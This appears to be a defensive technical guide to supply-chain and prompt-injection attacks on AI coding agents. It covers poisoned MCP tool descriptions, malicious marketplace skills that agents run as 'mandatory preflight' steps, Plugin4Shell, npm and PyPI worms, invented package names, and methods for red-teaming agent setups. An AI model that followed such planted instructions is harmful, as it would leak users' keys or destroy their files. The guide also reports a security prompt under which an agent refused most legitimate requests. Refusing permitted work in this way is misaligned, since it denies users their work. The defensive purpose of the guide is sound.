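An MCP server gives the harness a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it expects. The harness puts the descriptions in the context to guide when the model uses each tool. In April 2025 Invariant Labs showed that a description can carry malicious instructions, an attack it called tool poisoning. Its test server offered a tool for adding two numbers, whose description told the model to read the user's SSH key first and pass it as an extra input. Cursor's agent did so. The approval window showed a request to add two numbers and displayed only part of the input containing the key.

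A poisoned tool can do harm even if the agent never uses it, because its description is already in the agent's context. In another of Invariant Labs' tests, a tool description from one server made the agent send emails to the attacker through a legitimate server's email tool. A team that reviews each server separately would miss this.

A server can also send harmless descriptions until the user approves it, then send different ones. Red Hat points out that what a remote server returns can change without a commit, a review or automated tests. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial MCP server for sending email that ran on users' own machines, had behaved normally for 15 versions and then started copying every message to the server's author.

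A harness can catch some of these changes by storing a hash of each tool's description and inputs when the user approves it, then asking for approval again if the hash changes. This check would not have caught postmark-mcp, because the tool's description could stay the same while its code changed. It also doesn't cover the text a tool returns, which is different every time.

### Malicious skills in marketplaces

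In February 2026 a campaign called ClawHavoc spread credential-stealing malware through fake productivity skills on ClawHub, the public registry for the assistant agent OpenClaw. Many of the skills listed a "prerequisite" for the user to install, which was the malware. A scan of the skill's own files could therefore find only a link.

The danger from malicious skills varies greatly between marketplaces. *SkillGate* (2026) reports 1,184 malicious packages on ClawHub, roughly 20% of the skills listed, which implies a registry of about 5,900. In Chen and colleagues' SkillsMP sample, 0.5% of the skills were malicious, and a survey of 98,380 skills from community registries confirmed 157 as malicious (0.16%). The two lower figures count only skills that researchers confirmed as malicious, so they may miss some, while ClawHub's figure comes from the aftermath of a mass attack. None of the three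 is a good estimate of the risk in an unsurveyed marketplace.

An attacker can also take over a skill that was safe at first. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* cites the company's earlier finding that 925 skills already in use had been hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR also says it published a malicious skill as a test, and that the skill spread until the company controlled more than 26,000 agents. AIR sells a vetted marketplace, so it benefits from alarm about the open ones, but both attacks exploit a real weakness in trusting skills for their popularity or past good behaviour, which are weak evidence that the next version is safe.

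Some harmful skills don't need to mention malware. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes how a marketplace skill can steer which packages Claude Code installs. A developer who installs a skill for managing dependencies expects it to recommend packages, so a recommendation to use a particular source seems normal. The malicious code arrives later in a package, and the installation looks ordinary to the developer.

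### The tampered Amazon Q extension

Checking the publisher's name wouldn't have protected users of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. In July 2025 an attacker added code to the assistant's VS Code extension using a GitHub token with excessive permissions that Amazon had left accessible to the project's build system. Amazon then released the altered extension as version 1.84.0 through its normal channel.

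The added code was designed to start Amazon's agent with its approval checks off and give it an English-language prompt to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer resources were affected. It withdrew the version and replaced it with 1.85.0. Nearly a million people had installed the extension, so the syntax error may have prevented far more damage than any review did.

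### Project settings that act when a folder opens

Teams often store agent settings in a repository so that everyone uses the same hooks and MCP servers. Anyone who downloads the repository gets those settings. Claude Code's workspace trust prompt is supposed to come first, but researchers at the security company Check Point found ways for a malicious project to act before it.

Check Point demonstrated attacks through a project's hooks and MCP server entries, both of which start ordinary programs without involving the model. CVE-2025-59536 covers versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111, which could run a project's code before the developer accepted the trust prompt. CVE-2026-21852 covers versions before 2.0.65, in which a project's settings could redirect Claude Code's model requests to an attacker's server. Claude Code sent those requests, which contained the developer's API key, before asking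 whether the developer trusted the project.

Anthropic fixed both flaws, but a project the developer trusts can still run hooks. Its settings may have become malicious since the developer last looked, for example because a package worm planted a hook.

Git's own settings can start programs too. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that let a received repository run commands through seven coding agents, four of them unpatched at publication. Cloning a repository doesn't copy its owner's Git settings, but a zip file or shared folder can include them, so projects received that way need more caution.

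### How readily agents follow a malicious skill

In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens once a malicious skill is in a project. They took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library that security teams use to imitate real attacks. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, in one sentence of up to 25 words, which produced 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a "mandatory preflight" step, a routine check to run before starting work, and the researchers placed it among legitimate skills.

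The researchers then asked Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code to review the project's files for available skills and tools before building a simple web app. The harness approved every action automatically, and each run lasted at most 120 seconds. Three small language models judged the logs by majority vote. An attack counted as successful if the agent said it would run the command or confirmed that it had.

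| Result | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 2,816 | 2,813 |
| Success by majority vote | 95.5% | 71.6% |
| Success after a correction for statements of intent that the judges missed | 96.1% | 74.0% |
| Estimate using a person's labels where the judges disagreed | 95.5% | 70.9% |
| Success for commands that send data out, after the correction | 95.5% | 38.5% |
| Runs in which the agent recognised the attack and refused | 17 | 95 |

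The two agents recognised the danger in only 112 of 5,629 runs (2%). Most attacks that failed did so because the agent overlooked the step or moved on without committing to it. Qwen Code declined the step as irrelevant to the web app in 74 runs, while Gemini CLI never did. The choice of model to write the description made little difference. Llama-3-8B, which can run on a laptop, was about as effective as the commercial models, so an attacker doesn't need a strong model to disguise a command.

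However, the rates measure stated intentions. A separate check found evidence that the command had executed in only one of the 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and a restrictive sandbox, which cut agents off before the command finished. That is plausible, but elsewhere they say the 120-second limit is long enough for an agent to run the command or decline it. The study can't show how often a malicious skill would do damage. That would require repeating the test with more time and a sandbox that permits the commands.

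The Qwen Code figure is also less certain than it looks. One judge put its rate at 22.4% and another at 94.8%, because the agent often mentioned the step without clearly agreeing to it. The human check supports the majority vote, but one of the researchers did that check.

Yang and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound because they used a single, simple disguise. But some of their other choices favoured the attacker. They designed the disguise to give the command the highest priority, instructed the agent to look for skills, and required no human approval. They also tested only two products, running Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Plus, so the results are not direct evidence about Claude Code, Codex or Copilot, or about the strongest models of late 2026.

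The study implies that it makes more sense to catch a bad skill before installation than to rely on the model to reject it afterwards. Skills tell an agent how to work, so an agent that obeys a "mandatory" step in one is doing roughly what its designers intended. Yang and colleagues propose a scanner that compares a skill's description with what its commands do, but they haven't evaluated one.

### Plugin4Shell

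Vetting a plugin protects a team only if the agent installs the vetted version. Marketplaces try to ensure this by pinning a plugin to one commit, a saved snapshot of its repository. Git identifies each commit by a 40-character hash of its contents, so changing the snapshot changes the hash.

On 17 September 2026, AIR Security disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit without checking that they had received it. Git allows a branch (a line of development) to have almost any name, including one that looks like a commit hash. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Git used the branch when a name could refer to either a branch or a commit. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute new code, which the agent would install and report as the reviewed commit. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but could then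 switch to a misleadingly named branch.

The attacker had to control the plugin's repository, either as its author or by stealing an account or taking over an abandoned project. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reports that if automatic updates were on, the agent fetched the malicious code without any action by the victim.

The repair takes one extra check. After fetching a plugin, the agent looks up which commit is actually in the folder and stops if it doesn't match the pin. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

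| Product | Status | What the vendor's pages showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying plugin checkouts |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No sign of a check on the installed commit |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it | Google moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

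AIR had reported the flaw to all four vendors in June. As of 18 September, none had published an advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number. As with Comment and Control, teams that rely on security alerts would not have received one about this flaw. Copilot users should check whether GitHub has published an advisory since then.

AIR says in its headline that the flaw affected millions of agents, but that is how many people used the four products. The number who could have been attacked was probably much smaller. AIR notes that a marketplace could block the version of the attack that uses hash-like names by accepting only repositories hosted on GitHub, which rejects such names. For Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the danger therefore came mainly from plugins hosted elsewhere. Restricting hosts doesn't help with Gemini CLI, and AIR is right that only a check inside the agent makes the pin reliable.

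### What Agent Plugins 1.0 secures

Agent Plugins 1.0, an open standard that Vercel developed with Amazon, Anysphere (the maker of Cursor), GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, removes most of the work of repackaging one agent's plugin for another. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) notes that the standard came out on 6 August 2026, one day after Yang and colleagues submitted their study. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* lists support in ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code.

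The *Agent Plugins Specification* sets rules for plugins and the programs that load them. Its main security rule is that every path a plugin supplies must lead to a file inside the plugin's own folder, and the agent must reject shortcuts that point elsewhere (*Agent Plugins 1.0*, 2026). The standard also limits where variables can appear. For example, a plugin can use them in the inputs to a program, but not in the program's name or the address of a remote server.

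These rules prevent a plugin from passing off one of the developer's files as its own. They don't restrict a program once it starts, so an MCP server that follows every rule can still open the .env file. Version 1.0 has no permission prompts, code signing, proof of origin, secret handling or required sandbox. *Agent Plugins 1.0*, an article on Blake Crosley's website, adds that registries, updates and allowlists are left to each tool.

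The standard covers only skills and MCP servers. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that it leaves out hooks, commands and rules because they don't yet have consistent meanings or security models across tools. Tools can still support them separately. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* shows that a Claude Code plugin can include hooks that run scripts, so a reviewer can't assume that a plugin contains only skills and MCP servers.

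A common format makes both good and malicious plugins easier to share. One review can now cover several tools if the reviewer considers the tool with the fewest restrictions, because a skill that is harmless in an agent that asks for approval before each command may be harmful in one that doesn't.

### A vetting procedure

Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, recommends treating a coding agent as untrusted code that an adversary can steer. The same attitude suits its add-ons. Suppose the developer of the climbing-gym booking service wants a plugin for deploying the site. It contains a skill, two scripts and a remote MCP server run by the hosting company. The developer could vet it like this:

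1. Find out who publishes it. The developer follows a link from the hosting company's website instead of searching a marketplace, where an impostor could use a similar name. They also check whether the repository has recently changed owners. This rules out crude fakes, but Amazon Q's users would have passed the same check.
2. List what it can reach. The server supplies text, holds a credential and receives data, so it adds one entry to each list in the developer's inventory. In the locked-down configuration, that raises the count from 5 paths to 6 × 2 × 2 = 24. The developer gives it a token that can deploy only to a test site and keeps that token out of the configuration file.
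3. Read the instructions as well as the code. The developer opens the skill and the tool descriptions as raw text. Each command should have an obvious connection to deployment. A prerequisite from another site, a request for unrelated files or a rule about how to use other tools is a reason to stop.
4. Pin the reviewed version and verify it. The developer copies the reviewed commit into a repository of their own, installs the plugin from there and compares the installed commit's hash with the one they reviewed. A remote server can't be pinned this way, so they save its tool descriptions and look for changes.
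5. Put it on an allowlist. In a company, an administrator approves the plugin once, and the agents refuse anything that isn't on the list.
6. Review later changes to settings. Any edit to hooks, MCP entries, approval rules, instruction files or the model's address needs a person's approval before it enters the main branch. The same applies when the agent proposed the edit.

Copying the plugin in the fourth step takes control of it away from its original author, and would have blocked Plugin4Shell even in an unpatched agent. It also stops automatic updates, which delays improvements and security fixes until the developer reviews the new version. The approach therefore suits a small plugin better than a large extension that changes every week. Developers should still update the agent itself promptly, because older versions of Claude Code and Codex don't verify pins.

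A second model can help with the reading, particularly for long skills, by listing every command and explaining what it does. Like the reader in the dual LLM pattern, it should have no tools. A clean report from it is weak evidence, since a skill can include text claiming that it is safe. Running the plugin in a virtual machine with fake credentials gives better evidence, as it did for Chen and colleagues, but a malicious plugin may do nothing harmful until it finds something worth stealing.

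Allowlists work only if the agent has no other way to load an add-on. Copilot, for instance, offers a community marketplace by default, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that since November 2026 administrators can require all skills, agents, hooks, MCP servers and extensions to arrive through plugins. This gives a company one place to check them but makes it more dependent on the plugin installer, so an administrator should confirm that the company's version of Copilot verifies pins before relying on the setting.

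Few small teams will follow every step for every add-on. They can save the most effort by installing fewer add-ons, especially where a short instruction written by the team would do the same job. For example, a skill that explains how to deploy one website may be only a page long, and if the developer writes that page, no outside author can change it.

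## Checking the packages and models the tool brings in

A plugin that passes every check can still do harm through the packages it depends on, and so can the developer's own project. Most packages come from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Many packages can run a script during installation, for example to compile a component for the developer's machine, and that script has the same access to credential files as the developer.

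Packages also bring in other packages. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which reports on current attacks, describes one common chain of dependencies. A developer who installs ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, also gets file-entry-cache, flat-cache and keyv. Attackers poisoned all three in August 2026, and very few victims had installed any of them directly.

Someone who installs a package by hand has a chance to notice an odd name or a version released minutes ago. This safeguard is weak, because many people copy installation commands without checking them. But nobody gets that chance when an agent installs packages without asking, or when an editor extension or MCP server fetches them at startup.

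### Nx and the victim's own AI tools

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with 4.6 million downloads a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). The attack began in Nx's build pipeline, where a workflow inserted the title of each pull request into a command, so a hostile title could run code (Strumpflohner, 2025, *S1ngularity*). The attackers used this flaw to steal the project's npm publishing token. Clinejection later exploited a similar flaw, but in that case a model acted on the text.

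After installation, the malicious Nx packages ran a script that searched for secrets and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories. The script also tried to use AI tools already on the machine, including Claude and Gemini, to help with the search. Agents adapted well to unfamiliar machines in Liu and colleagues' tests, but the published totals for Nx don't separate what the AI tools found from what ordinary scanning found.

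The malicious Nx packages were available for four hours. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises* reports more than 2,000 unique leaked secrets. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public, at least 6,700 of them according to TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*. Some victims never chose to install the new version, because some versions of the Nx extension for VS Code ran the latest Nx automatically, according to isotope13's *Nx Build "s1ngularity" Supply Chain Attack*.

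### Shai-Hulud

The Nx attackers published the bad packages themselves. Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared on npm in September 2025, automated that step by using credentials stolen from one victim to infect and republish other packages. Unit 42 says it compromised hundreds of packages and regards it as the point where npm attacks went from a nuisance to a serious threat.

Shai-Hulud's source code became public in May 2026, so anyone can now adapt it and start a new outbreak. Old versions still work too. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that the security company Aikido found an already documented Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases that September.

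### LiteLLM and the model keys around it

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call models from many companies through one interface, so a machine that runs it is likely to hold API keys for several of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. The malware looked for environment variables, where such keys are often stored, along with SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

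The attackers got into LiteLLM's build pipeline through Trivy, a security scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities. Someone had compromised Trivy, and the pipeline ran it without pinning its version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which also held long-lived publishing credentials. The scanner could therefore read credentials it did not need.

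Version 1.82.7 ran the malware when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could run even if no program used LiteLLM. Neither malicious version relied on an install script.

A developer at the research company FutureSearch discovered the attack after their computer was infected through the Cursor editor. Cursor had started an MCP server, and the program that launched it downloaded the server's dependencies. One was LiteLLM, with no limit on the version, so the launcher fetched a release that was only minutes old. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* stresses that the attack involved no prompt injection. The developer might not have noticed anything without a bug in the malware, which made it start copies of itself until the computer froze with about 11,000 processes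 running.

Accounts of the scale differ:

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

The last row comes from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and its figures are consistent with one another. They imply about 780 downloads a minute, or 46% of LiteLLM's usual 1,700 a minute, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the latest version. The figures don't measure the number of victims, because an automated build can download the same package many times, and version 1.82.7 was harmless on machines that never loaded the proxy.

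Many more projects were exposed indirectly. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions.

### ChainDrop

On 4 August 2026, ChainDrop, a worm descended from Shai-Hulud, spread through npm. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* gives Aikido's figures of at least 868 packages but only about 1,380 versions. The exact size is uncertain, but more than 400 packages is a safe minimum.

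The attack worked like this:

1. An attacker took over a maintainer's GitHub account and added the malware to several projects. The projects' own release workflows then published 11 infected packages, including keyv, which has more than 150 million downloads a week.
2. When someone installed an infected package, a script started the worm in the background and let the installation finish normally. The package's original code still worked.
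3. The worm collected credentials from files, environment variables and, on GitHub's CI runners, the memory of running programs. Memory can hold short-lived tokens that never reach a file.
4. With a stolen npm token, the worm found every package the victim could publish, added itself and released a new version of each.
5. With a stolen GitHub token, it could add settings files to the victim's repositories.

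Those files targeted people who use coding tools. One made VS Code run the malware when a developer opened the folder, and another added a hook that ran when a Claude Code session started. A colleague's repository could therefore infect a developer's machine even if the developer didn't install a package. Likhith describes both as working routes, but Unit 42 found that in the build it analysed, only the VS Code route reached the main malware. The Claude Code hook failed because the worm had put the file it needed in a different folder. An attacker could easily correct that mistake, so teams should still check for such hooks.

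### Package names that models invent

A model can also cause an infection without any legitimate package being compromised, by recommending a package that doesn't exist. In what is called slopsquatting, an attacker finds out which names models tend to invent, registers one and waits for somebody to install it.

In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models name software packages that do not exist. They gave programming questions to 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The study found 205,474 different invented names.

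Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The November version of the paper checks each name against the live registries, using two methods on two separate days:

| Model | Package mentions that were invented |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
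| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

These rates are about the same as those of commercial models two years earlier. Open-weight models did much worse than commercial ones then, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, did not do much worse than the rest. All five models had 104 invented package names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. The five do not include the strongest models of late 2026, whose rates may differ.

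Attackers don't yet seem to exploit invented package names often. Somebody registered about 1% of the names within six months, and Churilov found one that received malware after the test. If every name were equally likely to be registered, a 4% invention rate would mean about one package mention in 2,500 (4% × 1%) pointed to a newly registered name. That average probably understates the danger from a deliberate attack, since an attacker would choose the names that models invent most often. At least 23 of the invented names had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

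A list of the invented names had been public for six months, which gave Churilov an unplanned test of whether publication led to more of them being registered. There was no detectable effect, but the study can rule out only an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, so a rise from 1% to 3% remains possible.

The models in these studies answered each question once. A coding agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error and can correct itself. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and there is no error to prompt the agent to check the package.

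### Downloaded model files

Most coding agents call a model on its vendor's servers, but some teams download models and run them locally. Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which contains instructions for rebuilding saved objects. Those instructions can call other functions, so loading a malicious file can run an attacker's code under the developer's account before anyone uses the model.

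The safetensors format stores only the model's numbers and a description of them, so a program can load the file without running any code from it. GGUF, a common format for models on laptops, also stores data instead of Python code. Both are safer than pickle, although a bug in the program that reads the file could still let an attacker in. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, by default restrict what a pickle file can do, and developers shouldn't turn that restriction off to make an unfamiliar model load.

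Some model repositories include separate Python code, and a safe file format doesn't protect users who allow that code to run. A safe format also can't show whether someone trained the model to write insecure code.

### Which defence would have stopped which attack

The table assumes that a team had each defence in place before the attack. It covers only ChainDrop's infected packages, because none of these defences would stop the settings files that the worm added to repositories.

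| Defence | Nx | Shai-Hulud | LiteLLM | ChainDrop packages | Invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with hashes | Yes, except through the editor extension | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three-day waiting period | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably | Only if somebody reports the package in time |
| Install scripts disabled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the malware needs an install script |
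| Private registry of approved versions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing releases that lose their provenance | Yes | Only for packages that normally have it | No | Not for the first 11 | No |

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, including indirect ones, with a hash of each file. The installer rejects any file that doesn't match its hash. A version number alone doesn't guarantee that the files are unchanged. Until July 2026, somebody with a stolen token could add a new file to an old release on PyPI. Willison quotes PyPI's announcement that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old.

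A lockfile made during an attack keeps the malicious version in place. Unit 42 found this problem after npm had restored clean versions of packages infected by ChainDrop. A project's lockfile also doesn't cover programs that fetch their own packages, such as the Nx extension or FutureSearch's MCP server.

**Waiting periods.** A package installer can ignore versions less than a few days old, which gives other people time to find malware. Even a one-day wait would have outlasted the Nx and LiteLLM attacks. PyPI recommends setting the wait for the whole machine, which also helps with tools that ignore the project's lockfile. The installer pnpm has had a 24-hour waiting period by default since April 2026, but npm's is off unless someone turns it on, according to the blogger Stéphane Robert.

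The main objection is that waiting also delays security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose package updates, therefore skip the wait for security updates. Waiting also depends on somebody else finding the malware, and in the LiteLLM attack a victim found it. If everyone waited, discovery would depend on companies that scan new releases. These companies can be fast, and StepSecurity flagged ChainDrop's releases within minutes. But malware that stayed dormant for a week could go undetected by the scanners until the wait was over.

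**Disabled install scripts.** Version 12 of npm, released on 8 July 2026, doesn't run packages' install scripts unless the project allows them. ChainDrop relied on these scripts and still spread four weeks later, presumably because many machines had older versions or used other installers. The new default breaks some packages that need to compile code, so teams have to approve those individually. Blocking install scripts also doesn't stop malware that runs when a program loads the package, as in LiteLLM 1.82.7.

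GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm stores the list of approved scripts in package.json, an ordinary project file. A coding agent that can edit this file might approve a blocked script just to make an installation work.

A company can run a private registry and make its tools install from it. This gives the strongest protection of the options in the table, but only if a person or a reliable check approves each version. A registry that automatically copies every new release will also copy malicious ones, and may keep them after the public registry has removed them. Approval takes continuous work, so a private registry suits companies better than individual developers.

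A provenance attestation is a signed record of which repository, commit and workflow produced a package. The malicious Nx versions had none, which helped the Nx team recognise them, but npm still let people install them. LiteLLM was not using trusted publishing, the system that normally produces these records on PyPI, so its legitimate releases probably had no attestations either.

FutureSearch argues that trusted publishing would have prevented the LiteLLM attack, since there would have been no long-lived token to steal. But LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI, which PyPI doesn't list as supporting trusted publishing, so the team would have had to move its releases to another platform first. If the scanner had still shared an environment with the release job, the attackers might still have published through the approved workflow.

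ChainDrop shows that this is a realistic concern. Its first 11 packages had valid attestations because the projects' real workflows had built them from commits the attacker added. The attestations were accurate, but they couldn't show that the maintainer had agreed to those commits. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw in trusted publishing itself, reported in October.

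### Package rules for the booking service

For a small team, using a lockfile for routine installations and a waiting period for updates gives the most protection for the least work. The developer of the climbing-gym booking service could let the agent install whatever is already in the lockfile without asking, but require approval for any new package or version. The approval request should show the package's age and a link to its source code, because an invented package name can look normal. Changes to the waiting period or the list of approved scripts should also need the developer's approval.

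The virtual machine described earlier limits the damage if a bad package still gets in. ChainDrop would find only the test database password there. It would have no npm token to spread with, and the proxy would block its connection to the attacker's server. Its fallback, publishing stolen data in a new GitHub repository, would fail because the credential broker can only read the existing one. The worm could still add its settings files to the project, so the developer should look for changes in the .vscode and .claude folders before applying the agent's patch.

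## Testing the defences and responding to a leak

The locked-down setup for the booking service depends on the proxy refusing unknown servers, the credential broker being able only to read, and the agent being unable to edit its own settings. One wrong line in a configuration file can disable any of these protections. The developer can find such mistakes by attacking the setup with harmless instructions and fake credentials.

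### Fake credentials as alarms

A canary token is a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. It gives access to nothing, but any attempt to use it alerts its owner.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, caught a real intruder this way in April 2025. The intruder exploited a vulnerable GitHub workflow and copied the secrets the workflow could reach. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) explains that the company had stored fake AWS keys among the real ones. When the intruder ran TruffleHog, a program that checks whether keys work, its request to Amazon set off an alert. The company used separate fakes for the whole organisation and for individual repositories, so the alert also showed where the intruder had got in. Some free canary tokens would not have set off an alert, because TruffleHog recognises them without contacting Amazon.

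Tracebit's *Detecting CI/CD supply chain attacks with canary credentials* describes a tool that puts short-lived fake credentials into each build job. Tracebit, which sells such tools, replayed the attack on Trivy, the scanner through which attackers reached LiteLLM. The malicious code collected the fake credentials along with everything else, and an alert followed. However, Tracebit had changed the code to try the credentials immediately, so although the replay shows that this malware would steal them, it doesn't show how soon attackers would use them.

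A canary token raises no alarm if the thief never tries it, so a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing leaked. Alerting can also fail, and Grafana Labs advises triggering a few tokens on purpose to check that somebody receives the alerts.

### Testing each layer separately

A test also needs unique, harmless strings that are easy to find in logs. Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI*, a benchmark for coding agents, plants such strings in files and environment variables, then searches the agent's tool calls for them. It blocks all network access but can still detect an attempted leak. A simple search will miss a string that the agent has encoded, so somebody should also read the raw requests.

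The developer of the booking service could run the test like this:

1. Copy the agent's setup to a machine with no real secrets. Keep the same model, versions, permission settings and network rules.
2. Put a different fake credential everywhere the inventory lists a real one, including places the agent shouldn't be able to reach.
3. Place a harmless test instruction at each entry point in the inventory: an issue, a pull request, an error report, a web page and a package's documentation. Each one asks the agent to send a fake credential to a server the developer controls. *AgentBouncer* (2026) used a similar arrangement of decoy files and test servers for 340 attacks on coding agents.
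4. Give the agent an ordinary task that requires it to read the planted text. Record separately whether the text entered the context, whether the model proposed the action, whether the harness blocked it and whether the fake credential reached the server.
5. Try the forbidden actions directly from inside the virtual machine, without the model. Otherwise, a model that refuses every instruction leaves the sandbox and proxy untested. Make one permitted request as well, as Kenney and colleagues did with their vault, to confirm that the connection works.
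6. Compare the settings and instruction files with copies made before the test, then start a new session. Planted text may first change a file and do its damage later. The benchmark in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026) marks those two steps separately.
7. Run similar legitimate tasks without an attack, to see how much useful work the defences prevent.

The last step guards against a defence that works by refusing nearly everything. When Fu and colleagues added an explicit security policy to the prompt of GPT-5.4-mini, attacks succeeded 11.3% of the time, but the agent carried out only 20.7% of comparable legitimate requests. With a general warning instead, it carried out 88.7% of the legitimate requests and 66.0% of the attacks.

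### What a combined score hides

Suppose two setups each face 100 test instructions, with these invented results:

| Result | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction entered the context | 100 | 100 |
| The model proposed the leak | 2 | 60 |
| The harness or proxy blocked it | 0 | 58 |
| Data left | 2 | 2 |

Both setups leak 2% of the time, but setup A relies entirely on its model to prevent leaks. If an update made that model as easy to fool as the one in setup B, setup A would leak about 60 times. The owner of setup A needs to repair the harness and network rules, while the owner of setup B would gain more from a better model. The first row matters too, because an agent that never opened the planted file would also leak nothing.

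CodeIPI's main score counts a test as passed only if the agent resists the injection and finishes the task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 75.6% and GPT-4o scored 62.2%, although GPT-4o resisted more injections (85.7% against 68.6%). GPT-4o scored lower because it finished only 73.3% of its tasks, while Sonnet 4 finished them all. Both models are old, but a team comparing newer ones by a single score could also choose the one that resists fewer injections. Inspect Evals publishes the separate rates as well, so teams can compare models on each.

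### Small failure rates and repeated attempts

An attacker who can file one issue can usually file a hundred. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 100 attempts, that is about 63%.

A similar calculation shows how little a clean test proves. If no attack succeeds in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time, which is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

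| Trials without a success | Upper bound on *p* | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 720 | 0.42% | 34% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The third row corresponds to Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attempts against Claude Code's auto mode. The true success rate may be far below the bound, but the test alone can't show that. Testing the sandbox and proxy directly is often more efficient, since a fixed rule that blocks a request once should block it every time.

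The bound assumes independent trials of the same kind of attack. Running one planted sentence 300 times gives good evidence about that sentence but very little about other wordings. One hidden problem, such as a server that was down all afternoon, can also affect many trials at once. Kenney and colleagues note that their 16 successful checks, which they chose to cover different risks, can't support an estimate of how often the vault would fail.

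Real attempts aren't independent either, because an attacker learns from failures. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a program that hides malicious code in a project and revises the disguise according to how a coding agent reacts. On one agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a single untuned attempt at data theft succeeded in 2.9% of projects. The full program, which also chose inconspicuous places for the code and reused earlier successes, succeeded in 76.5%.

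The program needed about eight trials per project for the harder kinds of attack. Eight independent attempts, each with a 2.9% chance of success, would produce at least one success only about 21% of the time, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain, though, because the 2.9% appears to represent one success in 34 projects.

A team that tests with a fixed set of attacks therefore measures protection against an attacker who doesn't adapt. Attacks tuned on a different agent can also mislead, because they may not transfer well. In the same study, data-theft attacks tuned on Claude Code worked 78.6% of the time on three other agents, but attacks tuned on those agents worked only 32.3% of the time on Claude Code. The team should spend some of its test budget on a person or program that can see the results and revise the attacks for the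 team's setup.

### What the benchmarks measure

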